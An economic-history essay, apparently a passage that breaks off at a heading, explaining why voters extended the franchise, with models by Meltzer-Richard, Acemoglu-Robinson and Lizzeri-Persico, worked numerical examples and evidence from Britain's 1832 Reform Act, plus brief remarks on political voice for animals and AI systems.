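# Why Existing Electorates Extended the Vote, and What Follows for Animals and AI Systems

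## Why people with the vote would share it

The franchise, or suffrage, is the right to vote, together with the rules that determine who has it. For most of the history of elected government, only a small minority could vote. *Dynamic Enfranchisement* (Jack and Lagunoff, 2003) reproduces figures showing that about 2 percent of the people of the United Kingdom could vote in 1830. Acts of Parliament raised the share to 3.5 percent in 1832, 7.7 percent in 1867 and 15 percent in 1884, and by 1928 every man and woman over 21 had the vote. Other Western countries also extended the vote, at different speeds, and some restricted it again for a time. France gave all men the vote after the revolution of 1848, then took it away from 2.8 million of them in 1850.

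Revolutions account for some of these changes. In many others, the incumbents (existing voters or the politicians they had elected) agreed to let more people vote. Their consent is hard to explain, because each new voter makes every existing vote count for less. Jack and Lagunoff call voluntary extension "at first glance paradoxical". Anyone who proposes a political voice for animals or AI systems faces the same difficulty, since incumbents would again have to agree, and the newcomers would have much less to bargain with than Victorian workers had.

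### What a wider vote costs

The standard argument that incumbents should refuse concerns money. Meltzer and Richard (1981), in *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government*, imagine a government that taxes all earnings at one flat rate, t, and returns the revenue in equal payments to everyone. If average income is ȳ, each person receives tȳ. Someone who earns less than the average gets back more than she pays, so she wants some tax. She does not want a rate of 100 percent, because people work less as the rate rises and the revenue eventually shrinks. A voter with income y_d who could set the rate alone would raise it until

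ȳ + t(dȳ/dt) = y_d

The left side is the extra payment she would get from a slightly higher tax rate, after allowing for others working less. The right side is the extra tax she would pay. The poorer she is, the higher the rate she picks, and anyone with average earning power or above picks zero.

Under majority rule, the median voter, the one in the middle when voters are ranked by income, in effect sets the tax rate. When only people with property can vote, the median voter is fairly rich. Extending the vote to poorer people makes the median voter poorer, and the tax rate goes up.

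Suppose 101 voters are ranked by income, with the 51st as the median, and 100 people poorer than all of them are given the vote. The median of the new electorate of 201 is the 101st richest, who was the poorest of the old voters. The former median now faces a higher tax than she wanted, and so do the fifty people richer than she is. These 51 people lose from the change, so a majority of the old voters opposes it. Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, make this point in general form, and they prove a stronger result for politics that consists only of dividing up a fixed sum. Newcomers with votes then get a share, which leaves every existing voter with less, so all of them oppose the extension.

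Meltzer and Richard ask how a given voting rule affects taxes, not why the franchise widens. Their model leaves out public goods, services such as drains and street paving whose benefits spread to everyone, and its voters care only about their own consumption and leisure. Most explanations of real extensions add something the model omits. These explanations also have to fit the historical record. Jack and Lagunoff observe that most extensions admitted only some of the excluded, usually the group next down the social scale, and that decades could pass before the next extension.

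### Four accounts

The threat account holds that incumbents extend the vote to prevent revolt. Its best-known version is Acemoglu and Robinson's *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), which links a formal model to the British reform of 1832. Incumbents who fear revolt could offer the poor a handout, but the poor know that handouts may stop once the threat passes. Extending the vote gets around this commitment problem by giving the newcomers a say over later taxes. The account therefore predicts that extensions will come when revolt looks likely, including when a revolution in a neighbouring country makes one at home easier to imagine. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, tested the prediction about nearby revolutions in Europe between 1820 and 1938 and found robust evidence consistent with it. The account also predicts that the people admitted will be those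 able to revolt, and that there will be enough of them to outvote the old electorate, since a poor minority with votes still could not set the tax rate. Money should then flow to the newcomers and keep flowing after the threat has passed. The prediction about numbers fits badly with 1832, when the reform left only 3.5 percent of the population with the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson answer that a version of the model with a middle class could produce extension in steps.

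On the party-competition account, politicians extend the vote to groups they expect to support them. Llavador and Oxoby (2004), in *Partisan Competition, Growth and the Franchise*, describe a landowning party and an industrial party that disagree over economic policy, each looking among the excluded for people whose interests match its own. In 1874 Chilean conservatives pushed for votes for poorer farming people, whom they considered supportive. The German chancellor Otto von Bismarck expected peasants loyal to the king to vote as their landlords wished. On this account, the new voters need not pose a threat. Reform should come when a party with the power to pass it needs allies and thinks it has found some, and policy should then move towards that party's programme. The account also covers refusals and reversals, which the threat account handles less easily. The Danish Liberal prime minister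 J. C. Christensen froze electoral change when he suspected that his party would not benefit, and Canadian conservatives narrowed the franchise in 1885. The account's weakness is that election results alone cannot refute it, because a party that widens the vote and loses the next election may have misjudged whom the new voters would support.

In Lizzeri and Persico's public-goods account, incumbents extend the vote because a larger electorate makes politicians supply services that incumbents also want. Where few people vote, a politician can win by handing jobs, contracts or cash to some of them, and the other voters get nothing. With many more voters, the same favours are spread too thinly to win, and clean water for the whole town becomes the better offer. Voters who lose out under patronage therefore have a reason to want more voters. (The formal model comes up alongside the growth of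 British towns.) Extension should come when such services become more valuable, for instance when cities grow fast and epidemics spread through them. Lizzeri and Persico assume that the new voters lean towards neither party, so their number matters far more than who they are. That number has a ceiling, because a very large group would draw off more money than the better services are worth to incumbents. Spending should then shift from favours to services without much direct transfer to the poor, which distinguishes this account from the threat account. Its proponents do not treat the two as exclusive, and accept that fear of revolt probably helped reform along in Britain. *Political exchange and the voting franchise* contains a related idea, in which incumbents and excluded people strike a bargain that benefits both, with incumbents granting the vote in return for collective goods.

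On the moral-persuasion account, incumbents extend the vote because they come to think exclusion wrong. Extension should then follow the spread of an argument, and it could come without any unrest or party advantage. The people admitted should be whoever the argument covers, however few or weak they are. The account implies little about taxes or spending afterwards. Acemoglu and Robinson, who call this the Enlightenment view, object that the timing is wrong. Educated Europeans could read Rousseau and Paine in the early nineteenth century, yet the elites of Sweden and Germany gave way long after those of Britain and France. This is a good objection to the idea that books were enough, but a weaker one to the idea that opinion changed slowly, since it can change at different speeds in different countries. *Democratizing from Within*, preliminary work by Basu, Boix and colleagues on votes in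 the British House of Commons between 1830 and 1928, does find a slow change among Liberal members, who moved towards a wider franchise, faster from the middle of the nineteenth century, while Conservatives opposed almost every extension. But we cannot tell from votes alone whether members' consciences or their interests changed, and the paper's first analyses link much of the variation to social and economic modernisation.

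The right explanation may depend on which group was seeking the vote. *Conquered or Granted?* (2009), a statistical study of suffrage extensions worldwide since representative institutions began, strongly supports the threat account for extensions along class lines, while votes for women seem to have followed electoral considerations. Acemoglu and Robinson agree about class but attribute British women's suffrage mostly to changed attitudes. They reason that admitting women moves little money from rich to poor, which leaves more room for values to influence the decision. Teele (2020), in *Women & the Vote*, supports the electoral explanation for countries that admitted women gradually, after some men. The disagreement matters because women are the largest group to have gained the vote without, in Acemoglu and Robinson's judgment, posing a serious threat of revolution. *Democratization and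 the Franchise*, a review of three books on the subject, argues more broadly that most theories of why elites extend the vote fail to account for the later admission of women, minorities and the poor.

### An inequality for comparing cases

The four accounts name different benefits that might outweigh one cost, so a single line can hold them all. An incumbent favours extension when

R + E + G + aB > C

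R is the harm from revolt that extension avoids, E the electoral gain, and G the gain from better public services. B is the newcomers' benefit, and a is the weight the incumbent gives it. C is the cost of diluted power, including any higher taxes. The inequality is a way to compare cases, not a published result, and historical records don't directly show the values of its terms. Even R, which sounds the most concrete, is the feared harm from a revolt that did not happen. Aidt and Franck, in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, had to use actual riots as a stand-in for it.

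Each term counts only what extending the vote adds. If a one-off handout would calm the crowds just as well, R is zero, however angry they are. A handout might fail because of the commitment problem. Likewise, G is zero if the existing electorate could get its drains built without the new voters' help. The median-voter argument is the case in which R, E, G and a are all zero and C is positive, so nobody in the majority supports extension.

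Moral persuasion can change a, or an incumbent's estimate of B. Even a small a can be enough when there are many newcomers. Suppose that extending the vote would take £10 a year from each of a thousand incumbents and give £1 a year to each of ten thousand newcomers. C is £10, but B, summed over all the newcomers, is £10,000, so an incumbent should vote yes if she values a newcomer's pound at more than a thousandth of her own. Incumbents still refused for generations, which suggests that most people do not add up strangers' gains in this way, or that they deny there are any. Someone who believes that existing voters already look after the excluded will put B near zero. Some moral convictions do not fit aB well. A person who thinks exclusion is unjust whether or not the excluded would be better off is not weighing benefits, so including her view under aB is a simplification.

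### Who takes the decision

The weight of each term also depends on who decides. When a legislature votes, its members can lose their seats, so E and C affect them personally. On 22 March 1831 the House of Commons approved the principle of the British reform bill by 302 votes to 301, and some of those voting represented places that would lose their members under the bill. Legislators can also extend the vote before the people who elected them would agree to it. Lizzeri and Persico point out that in some models a government can change the franchise without the approval of most voters, whereas their own model requires at least a majority to agree.

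The 1831 general election gives only rough evidence of how many voters wanted to share the vote. After the one-vote majority, the prime minister, Charles Grey, asked the king to dissolve Parliament, and the election that followed "effectively became a referendum" on reform, in Aidt and Franck's words. The reformers won, and many Tory opponents lost their seats. But voters were choosing candidates and parties as well as policies, bribery was widespread, and patrons controlled many seats.

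In a referendum the existing voters decide directly, as Swiss men did on women's suffrage. Party advantage matters less to people who hold no office, so E is smaller for most voters. Votes also don't reflect how strongly people feel, so a few people with a great deal to gain cannot outvote many who would each lose a little. An extension approved by referendum is therefore the hardest kind to explain by politicians' calculations, though parties campaign in referendums too and some voters follow them.

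### Newcomers without leverage

Leverage is an excluded group's ability to harm or reward incumbents. Jack and Lagunoff give a general reason to think it is decisive. In their model, the incumbents' median voter extends the vote only if citizens' private actions, such as working, saving or joining a revolt, have effects that on balance benefit that voter. Extending the vote is worthwhile because it changes how people behave, and policy considerations alone will not persuade the median voter to give up power.

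Animals cannot organise a revolt or repay a party at the polls. AI systems are usually assumed to be unable to do so either, though that is easier to dispute. If so, R and E are zero for both. G is also doubtful, because in Lizzeri and Persico's argument services improve when politicians have to compete for the newcomers' votes, and politicians cannot campaign among animals. They could campaign among proxies, people who vote or speak politically on behalf of beings that cannot, but proxies would have interests of their own. That leaves aB to weigh against C. For animals, B might be very large because human decisions affect so many of them, and the main doubt is about a. For AI systems, it is uncertain whether B is above zero, since a system that cannot be better or worse off has nothing to gain from a vote.

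## Britain's 1832 reform and the threat of revolt

The Great Reform Act of 1832 is the best-known case for the threat account. The prime minister who carried it said he wanted to prevent a revolution, and riots had spread across the south of England in the months before the first vote on it. Enough records survive to compare the riots with the votes place by place. The Act is also an awkward case for the account, because the rioters did not get the vote.

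### How the bill became law

Before the Act, England's 244 constituencies sent 489 members to the House of Commons under rules that had barely changed for two centuries. Among the large industrial cities outside London, only Liverpool had members of its own. Dunwich, a port that had lost most of its medieval parishes to the sea, still elected two members, although only about 33 people there could vote. In many small boroughs a patron, usually a large landowner, in effect chose the members. People voted in public, which made them easy to bribe or pressure.

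The Tories had governed since 1807 and opposed any change to this system. After the general election of 1830 they could not agree on a prime minister, and Charles Grey formed a government from the rival faction, the Whigs. On 22 November 1830 he told the House of Lords that his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution" and that he was "reforming to preserve, and not to overthrow". He did not want democracy, and Acemoglu and Robinson quote him saying he opposed universal suffrage and the secret ballot. His bill moved seats from the smallest boroughs to the industrial cities and the counties. In the boroughs it gave the vote to men who occupied property worth at least £10 a year. In the counties it added several groups of tenants, including farmers who paid £50 a year in rent.

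Whig leaders had favoured a limited reform of this sort long before the riots. According to Aidt and Franck's *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), they did so partly on principle and partly because they expected property owners to support a government of Whig aristocrats. The riots therefore cannot explain why the Whigs wanted reform, but they may explain why the bill passed after nearly failing several times.

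In March 1831 the Commons approved the principle of the bill by a single vote. At the general election that followed, the reformers went from 220 to 289 of the 513 English and Welsh seats, but the House of Lords rejected the bill. In April 1832 the Lords accepted a revised version by nine votes, too small a majority to carry it through its later stages, and in May Grey resigned. Unrest broke out in the industrial towns of the Midlands and the North during what historians call the Days of May. The king, William IV, gave up on forming a Tory government under the Duke of Wellington and promised Grey enough new lords to pass the bill. The Tory lords let it through because they did not want to lose their majority, and it became law on 7 June 1832.

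### Why money might not be enough

An elite that fears revolt would rather give the poor money than power. But money may not prevent a revolt, because the elite cannot credibly promise to keep paying once the threat has passed. Acemoglu and Robinson model this commitment problem and show when it makes money insufficient.

It has two groups, a rich elite that governs and a poor majority without votes. Each person owns some capital, which earns a return A in the market or a lower return B at home. The government can tax only market income, and it pays out the revenue in equal shares. If it sets a tax rate above (A − B)/A, everyone does better by moving their capital home, and the revenue disappears. That fraction is therefore the highest tax rate anyone would choose. Each period then runs as follows:

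1. Everyone learns whether conditions favour a revolt. They do so with probability q, whatever happened in the period before.
2. The elite decides whether to extend the vote to everybody. If it keeps the vote to itself, it sets the tax rate, which may be zero.
3. The poor decide whether to revolt. If they don't, and they have the vote, they set the tax rate, because they are the majority.
4. People produce and receive their incomes.

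A revolt in a period of threat always succeeds. It destroys part of the capital, the poor share the rest from then on, and the rich get nothing. In a calm period a revolt would destroy everything, so nobody attempts one. The elite cannot take the vote back after extending it.

In calm periods the rich elite neither gives money to the poor nor extends the vote. When a revolt threatens, the elite can prevent it either by keeping power and taxing itself for the benefit of the poor, or by extending the vote. It prefers to tax itself, because it then pays only while the threat lasts, whereas a poor majority with votes will tax it at the highest rate in every period.

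Whether the poor will settle for money depends on how often the threat of revolt returns. If it returns in most periods, the elite has to pay in most periods, and the poor can count on the income. If it returns rarely, the poor expect very little after the current period and do better by revolting while they can. When q, the probability of a threat in a given period, is below a threshold that Acemoglu and Robinson call q*, transfers alone cannot prevent revolt.

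The result implies that a group able to revolt at almost any time is less likely to get the vote than a group whose chance comes once in a generation, which is the opposite of what most people would guess. Acemoglu and Robinson use this result to explain Germany's early welfare state.

### An example with numbers

Suppose 75 percent of people are poor. Each poor person owns 1 unit of capital and each rich person owns 9, which makes the average 3. A unit of capital earns 1 a year in the market and 0.6 at home, so the highest possible tax rate is 40 percent. A revolt leaves 40 percent of the capital intact. People value next year's income at 0.9 times the same income this year, so an income of 1 a year for ever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

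| | Poor person: income a year | Poor person: total value | Rich person: income a year | Rich person: total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite rule without transfers | 1 | 10 | 9 | 90 |
| Everyone has the vote | 1.8 | 18 | 6.6 | 66 |
| After a revolt | 1.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 |

If the poor have the vote, they tax all income at 40 percent. A poor person keeps 0.6 after tax and receives 1.2, which is 40 percent of the average income, for a total of 1.8. A rich person keeps 5.4 and also receives 1.2, for a total of 6.6. After a revolt, 40 percent of the capital is left, or 1.2 per person. Only the poor share it, and they are three quarters of the population, so each of them gets 1.6.

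In a year of threat, then, the poor will revolt if the elite offers nothing, because 16 is more than 10. They will not revolt if they have the vote, because 18 is more than 16. The remaining question is what they would get from an elite that keeps power and pays as much as it can whenever they threaten it. The answer is

18 − 7.2(1 − q)

If the threat came back every year, q would be 1 and the payments would never stop, so the poor would do as well as they would with the vote. Without the vote, they lose a payment worth 0.8 in each calm year. Future years are weighted 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on, which adds up to 9, so if every future year were calm they would lose 9 × 0.8 = 7.2. The expected loss is 7.2 multiplied by 1 − q, the chance that any given future year is calm.

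Setting the formula equal to 16 gives a q* of about 0.72, so the threat must return in nearly three years out of four for payments alone to prevent a revolt. If it returns one year in ten, the payments are worth only about 11.5 to the poor, and the elite must extend the vote or face a revolt. If it returns four years in five, full payments are worth more than 16, and the elite can keep power by taxing itself at about 37 percent in the years of threat.

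The example also gives values for two terms in the inequality for comparing cases, R + E + G + aB > C. Extending the vote costs a rich person 24 (90 minus 66), so C is 24. A revolt would cost her all 90. When q is below 0.72, money cannot prevent the revolt, so R is 90 and extending the vote is clearly worth it. When q is above 0.72, money can prevent it, so R is zero.

The outcome also depends on the other numbers. If each rich person owned 3 units of capital instead of 9, a revolt would be worth 8 to the poor, less than the 10 they already have, so they would pose no threat and get nothing. If half the capital survived a revolt instead of 40 percent, a revolt would be worth 20, and even the vote could not prevent it. The vote would also fail to prevent a revolt if home production earned 0.8 instead of 0.6, because the highest tax rate would fall to 20 percent and the vote would be worth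 only 14. The rich therefore extend the vote only if society is unequal enough to make revolt attractive and the poor can expect to gain a good deal from voting.

Four of the model's assumptions matter most. The first is that an extension is permanent. A poor majority that expected to lose the vote again, as many French men lost theirs in 1850, would have less reason to accept it in place of a revolt. The second is that the poor act as one person, so nobody has to organise them. The third is that the elite has no army to send, although in practice governments often repress protest before they consider giving in. The fourth is that both sides respond only to present conditions, so the poor cannot punish an elite for breaking its promises. Acemoglu and Robinson relax this last assumption and find that transfers then work at somewhat lower values of q, but below a certain value the elite still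 has to extend the vote.

### The riots and the election of 1831

Testing the threat account requires checking whether people who felt more threatened acted differently from others. Nobody recorded how afraid British voters were in 1831, but there are good records of what had happened near their homes.

The Swing riots began in the village of Sevenoaks in Kent on 3 August 1830, peaked in November and ended the following spring. Landless farm labourers burned haystacks, smashed threshing machines and extorted money and food from farmers, landowners and clergymen. Many victims received threatening letters signed by "Captain Swing", an invented avenger. The labourers were angry mostly about pay and work after a poor harvest, and few seem to have had any interest in Parliament. A Royal Commission that investigated in 1834 attributed 300 of 410 cases to low wages and unemployment, and the rest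 to agitators or beer shops.

Some frightened people believed the Swing riots had political aims. The *Morning Post*, a Tory newspaper, printed an anonymous letter claiming that Captain Swing was a statesman who would use the riots to bring in universal suffrage. The king's representative in Kent told the government that the rioters wanted a revolution. News had also arrived of the revolution that overthrew the French king in July 1830, and people in Preston had paraded the French tricolour through the streets.

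Nearly all the riots took place between the elections of 1830 and 1831. Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 of them and counted those within 10 km of each of the 244 English constituencies. The average was between nine and ten, but 35 constituencies had none. Most boroughs were small market towns, so voters and patrons would have heard about riots in the surrounding countryside from people they knew. Aidt and Franck then compared the number of riots with the share of each constituency's seats won by reformers, meaning the Whigs and a handful of Radicals, who wanted to go further but voted for the bill. They allowed for how each place had voted in 1826, its members' attitude to an earlier reform proposal, the power of patrons and the mix of local jobs.

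The reformers' share across England rose from 42.9 percent in 1830 to 56.6 percent in 1831. In the simplest comparison, each extra riot nearby was associated with a 0.47-percentage-point increase in that share, and the share was 5.2 points higher in places with at least 12 riots than in places with one or none. On this estimate, the riots raised the average share to 48.1 percent. Aidt and Franck describe that as about half of the national rise, though 5.2 points out of 13.7 is nearer two fifths. When they matched places that had more than one riot with otherwise similar places that had one or none, the difference was about 14 points.

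Both comparisons would be misleading if riots had tended to break out where voters were changing their minds for some other reason. To deal with this, Aidt and Franck used the way the riots spread. Labourers joined in when they saw or heard of others rioting, and the news travelled along the roads from Kent, so places farther from Sevenoaks by road would have had fewer riots for a reason unconnected with their politics. Aidt and Franck used a road map of the period to calculate how many days it would take to walk from Sevenoaks to each constituency at 30 km a day. Each extra day was associated with about one fewer riot in the neighbourhood and 2.6 points less for the reformers. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an effect of about 2.5 points per riot. That is five times the simplest estimate, and it implies a gap of 28 points between the quarter of constituencies with the most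 riots and the quarter with the fewest.

The method works only if distance from Sevenoaks affected the vote solely through the riots. Sevenoaks is close to London, so the distance might instead reflect contact with the capital. Aidt and Franck controlled for each place's links to London, its distance from other large towns and the type of farming around it. They also found that distance from Sevenoaks did not predict the result of the 1830 election, held before the height of the riots. But when they added latitude and longitude, the geographical controls together accounted for 84 percent of the variation in distance, leaving little from which to estimate an effect. A statistical test designed for such cases still detected one, so its direction is more certain than its size.

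Other checks support this finding. Riots between 50 and 75 km from a constituency made no difference to its vote, which suggests that people reacted to what they had seen or heard from neighbours. Food and labour riots from earlier decades did not predict the 1831 result, so the Swing riots were not simply a sign of places that were always restless. Aidt and Franck also considered whether voters had rewarded the Whigs for punishing the rioters. Counties that handed out harsher sentences elected more Whigs, but counties where the government set up special courts elected fewer. Accounting for these differences did not change the effect of the riots.

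Aidt and Franck conclude that without the riots the Whigs would not have won their majority and the bill would almost certainly have failed. They think reform would still have come eventually. This is about the strongest conclusion a single election can support, and the election was only one of several stages at which the bill could have failed.

### The Commons vote of March 1831

The members who passed the bill by one vote had won their seats the previous summer, before most of the riots. In a separate study of this vote, Aidt and Franck examined what might have persuaded them. English members opposed the bill by 237 to 229, but members from Wales and Ireland gave it a majority. The English members voted with their party, except for 37 Tories who supported the bill and eight Whigs who opposed it. Because the result was so close, these 45 members decided it.

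To measure what members had been exposed to, Aidt and Franck used a catalogue of protests that the historian Charles Tilly and his colleagues compiled from London periodicals. It lists 2,726 gatherings of ten or more people in England and Wales between January 1828 and the day of the vote, with about 1.2 million participants. Fewer than one in ten participants took part in anything violent. Aidt and Franck calculated how many people in each county had joined each type of protest and searched the Commons records for petitions about reform from each constituency.

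Taken separately, urban violence and peaceful campaigning both made members more likely to vote for the bill. The chance that a member voted for it rose by 24 percentage points for every 10,000 people who took part in urban violence in his county, and by 2.5 points for every 10,000 at peaceful gatherings about reform. Urban violence on that scale was rare, and a typical member's county had seen about 1,500 participants. Rural violence, which means the Swing riots, had no detectable effect. When Aidt and Franck put violence, peaceful campaigning and petitions into the same calculation, petitions and peaceful campaigning still made a clear difference, but urban violence no longer did.

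This is good evidence that peaceful campaigning mattered, and weaker evidence that urban violence did not. Some of the measures are closely correlated, so their effects are hard to separate. Aidt and Franck also calculated how many more English members would have voted for the bill if all of them had faced a fairly high rather than a fairly low level of each kind of pressure. The difference was eight to eleven votes for urban violence, about ten for petitions and about three for peaceful campaigning, any of which could have decided the result.

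It is also unclear which of the four accounts peaceful campaigning supports. Aidt and Franck suggest that petitions and meetings showed members how strongly people cared about reform, and so persuaded those who were unsure whether it was a good idea. That is close to the moral-persuasion account, but a member may also have changed his mind because he feared for his seat, which would fit the party-competition account. Members could also have feared that peaceful crowds, such as the more than 100,000 people who attended a single meeting in Warwickshire in May 1830, might not stay peaceful if Parliament refused reform. The records show what people did, so members' reasons have to be inferred from their votes.

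Self-interest also played a part. The bill raised the number of English county seats from 80 to 144 and gave the county vote to tenants whose landlords could influence them. Members for county seats were 27 percentage points more likely to support it than other members, after allowing for party. Yet members whose constituencies the bill would abolish were no more likely than others to oppose it.

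The Swing riots thus seem to have changed many votes in the election but none in the Commons a few weeks earlier. Voters and patrons lived in or near the countryside where the riots took place. Members of Parliament spent most of the winter in London, many had no home in their constituencies, and the disorder they saw for themselves was urban. The riots also could not change a member's party in March, because he had already won his seat, whereas voters could replace him in the election. Finally, the election study counts riots within 10 km, while the Commons study counts participants across a whole county, which would make effects that depended on first-hand experience harder to find.

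Aidt and Franck conclude that different causes can matter at different stages of the same reform. Different votes on a single Act can therefore provide evidence for different accounts.

### What investors feared

Bond prices offer a way to measure fear without counting riots. The British government borrowed by selling consols, bonds that paid a fixed sum every year and had no repayment date. A consol that pays £3 a year and sells for £75 yields 4 percent. If investors start to worry about the government's future and will pay only £60, the yield rises to 5 percent. Dasgupta argues in the Broadstreet blog post *How Did Democracy Emerge?* that such price changes show what people with money at stake really thought about a reform.

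In *How Did Britain Democratize?*, Dasgupta and Ziblatt tracked the yield on consols around the reforms of 1832, 1867 and 1884, and around two campaigns by the Chartists, a working-class movement for votes for all men, which Parliament refused. Investors saw more political risk before each reform, and yields fell afterwards, which supports the claim that wealthy people took the danger seriously. However, yields also fell after repression, so investors seem to have welcomed the end of a crisis, whether through reform or repression. This is a problem for the threat account, because if troops could have restored calm at a lower cost to the rich, R would have been zero.

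Dasgupta and Ziblatt also found that investors worried about political deadlock as well as unrest. Britain had both in May 1832, when Grey had resigned, the king could not form another government and there was disorder in the towns. The fall in yields after the Act could reflect relief at having a settled government. Some financial economists doubt that the bill moved securities prices much, and give more weight to which party would hold power and to the upheavals in continental Europe.

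Dasgupta and Ziblatt argue in *Capital Meets Democracy* that if extending the vote had moved power from economic and financial elites to workers, bond prices should have fallen and yields risen, the opposite of what happened. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the rich would be relieved to avoid a revolution but would regret the higher taxes. After 1832 investors had little to regret, because the Act gave workers so little power.

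### Who rioted and who gained the vote

The Act roughly doubled a very small electorate. Estimates for England in 1831 range from 344,000, counting only people who voted, to 450,000, allowing for those who stayed at home. After the reform, between 620,000 and 800,000 people could vote, in a population of 14 million. The share with the vote rose from 2–3 percent to 4–6 percent. The labourers who had burned haystacks still could not vote, because they rented neither £50 farms nor £10 houses.

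The example above shows how far this falls short of what the model requires. In that example, 25 of every 100 people are rich, so at least 26 of the 75 poor would need the vote before they could outvote the elite. Acemoglu and Robinson accept in a footnote that a smaller extension "has no commitment value".

The expected redistribution to the poor is also hard to find after 1832. Poor relief and town spending are tied to the growth of British towns, but incomes became less equal for decades. The Gini coefficient for England and Wales, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has all of it, rose from 0.400 in 1823 to 0.627 in 1871. Acemoglu and Robinson's own British examples of redistribution date from after the 1867 reform.

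Aidt and Franck offer a different explanation of how riots by one group could have led to votes for another. They argue that voters and patrons feared well-off radicals would use the labourers to start a revolution. A limited reform would satisfy middle-class and upper-class critics of the system, and without them the rioters would be much less dangerous.

Suppose, in the same example, that a revolt without middle-class leaders is so chaotic that only 20 percent of the capital survives, instead of 40 percent. A revolt is then worth 8 to the poor, less than the 10 they get from elite rule without transfers, so they stay quiet and the elite needs to give them neither money nor votes. But the elite does have to win over the potential leaders, who face the same commitment problem as the poor did. The Act looks more credible as a commitment to this group. If the electorate doubled, the newcomers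 made up about half of it, which gave them real influence over later Parliaments. They did not gain control, because 123 constituencies still had fewer than 1,000 voters and patrons kept much of their power in such places.

Some evidence supports this version. Organisations of middle-class reformers, such as the Birmingham Political Union, seem to have backed the unrest of the Days of May and may have organised part of it, so the people making the threat that month overlapped with those who stood to gain the vote. The failure of the Chartists also fits, since after 1832 working-class campaigners could no longer count on allies who needed the vote themselves. But the Chartists may have failed for other reasons, and the government was readier to use force against them than the model allows.

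Party advantage explains who gained the vote at least as well as the threat of revolt does. Before the farm labourers' riots began, the Whigs already planned to give property owners the vote because they expected their support. They never sought the labourers' support, before or after the Act. Judging by the 1831 election, the riots gave the Whigs the majority they needed to carry out this plan. Many farm labourers did not get the vote until the reform of 1884.

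## Britain's growing towns and the demand for public goods

Many of those who gained the vote in 1832 were middle-class householders in towns where drainage had not kept up with growth. Between 1820 and 1830, Bradford's population rose by 78 percent and Manchester's by 47 percent. Life expectancy in the large provincial cities in the 1830s was 29 years, more than ten years below the national figure. Existing voters suffered from these conditions too, and Lizzeri and Persico's model explains why they might have needed a larger electorate to get better drains.

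### Favours and drains

In a version of their simplest example, 100 people have £1 each. The government can tax away all the money and either build drains, which cost the whole £100 and are worth £3 to each person, or give the money to whichever people it likes. Only 50 people can vote. Two parties each want as many votes as possible, and voters support the party that offers them more.

1. The first party makes its promise. If it promised money, the second party could copy the list, strike off one voter and add a little to everyone else's share, which would win nearly every vote. The first party therefore promises drains.
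2. The second party replies. If it also promises drains, it gets half the votes. But £100 is enough to give 33 voters slightly more than £3 each, and 33 is two thirds of the electorate, so it promises money and wins.
3. The 33 favoured voters end up with about £3 each. The other 17 voters, and the 50 people without votes, pay their £1 and get nothing.

Now suppose all 100 people can vote. The £100 still buys only 33 votes, a third of the electorate, so the second party does better by promising drains as well. Whoever wins, everyone gets drains worth £3 to them.

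In the inequality for comparing cases, each of the 17 neglected voters now has a gain from better services (G) of £3 and a cost (C) of zero, because they had no favours to lose. Each of the 33 favoured voters gives up £3 in cash and gets drains worth £3. A voter who did not know which group she would be in would prefer the wide franchise, because she would get £3 for certain instead of an average of about £2 under the narrow one.

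The result depends on how much the drains are worth to each of the 50 voters. If they are worth less than £2, the voters would rather split the £100 among themselves. If they are worth more than £4, a party could not afford to offer even half of the voters more cash than that, so drains would win without any newcomers. The old voters need the newcomers' votes to get drains only if the value is between £2 and £4.

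The extension also has to be large enough, because a small one can leave existing voters worse off than none. If the electorate grew from 50 to 60, the 33 bought votes would still be a majority, and the old voters would have to compete with ten more people for the same favours. Their average benefit would fall from £2 to £1.67.

This argument is harder to apply to an electorate as small as Britain's before 1832. If only 5 people in 100 could vote, they could tax everyone £1 and take £20 each, so they would prefer to spend the money on drains only if the drains were worth more than £20 to each of them. The example exaggerates the problem, because no real government could have taken everything from people without votes. But when few people vote, most of the benefit of a public service goes to people who don't.

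### When a majority of voters gains

In Lizzeri and Persico's full model, the parties make their promises at the same time and can offer any mixture of cash and services. Voters also like one party more than the other for reasons that have nothing to do with money, such as religion or foreign policy. A voter supports party L rather than party R if

U(c_L + g(I_L)) > U(c_R + g(I_R)) + x

Here c is the cash each party promises her, I is what it would spend on services, and g(I) is what those services are worth to her. U is her satisfaction with the total, and x is how strongly she prefers party R for other reasons. If x is close to zero, a small sum will change her vote. Both parties offer the most cash to groups with many such people, the swing voters. They offer less, and sometimes none, to voters with strong loyalties.

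The existing voters as a whole would do best if spending on services rose until

g′(I) = 1/n

where n is the number of voters. The left side is what one more pound of spending is worth to each voter, and the right side is what she would get if the voters shared out that pound equally. Parties stop short of this point once some voters are getting no cash. A party would like to move still more money from loyal voters to swing voters, and the only way left to do so is to cut the services that both use.

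Extending the vote makes cash favours less attractive to both parties, because a pound in cash still reaches only one person while services reach every new voter at no extra cost. Both parties therefore shift money from favours to services. Whether existing voters approve depends on how valuable the services are. If services are worth little, every existing voter opposes an extension. If they are worth a great deal, the parties already spend most of the budget on them and give the rest to a small group of swing voters. All the other existing voters would then gain from an extension, and they can be a majority. They prefer a large extension to a small one in this case, so any limit on the number of new voters applies only when services are worth less. The swing voters who get the most cash never gain from an extension.

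A party cannot satisfy this discontented majority just by promising more services under the old franchise. Many of these voters are attached to the other party and would stay with it, and the party would lose more swing voters than it gained. These attachments also make reform easier to pass by referendum than through Parliament. The majority can vote for reform directly in a referendum, but in an election they have to back whichever party proposes it, even if they dislike its other policies. They will do that only if they care enough about later years. Politicians also have little reason to propose a change that mainly helps the voters they court least.

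If incumbents can choose whom to admit, they will choose people whose votes are expensive to buy. Lizzeri and Persico think these would usually be the better-off among the excluded, because a small favour matters less to them. This fits the step-by-step extensions that Jack and Lagunoff describe.

### Town government before and after 1835

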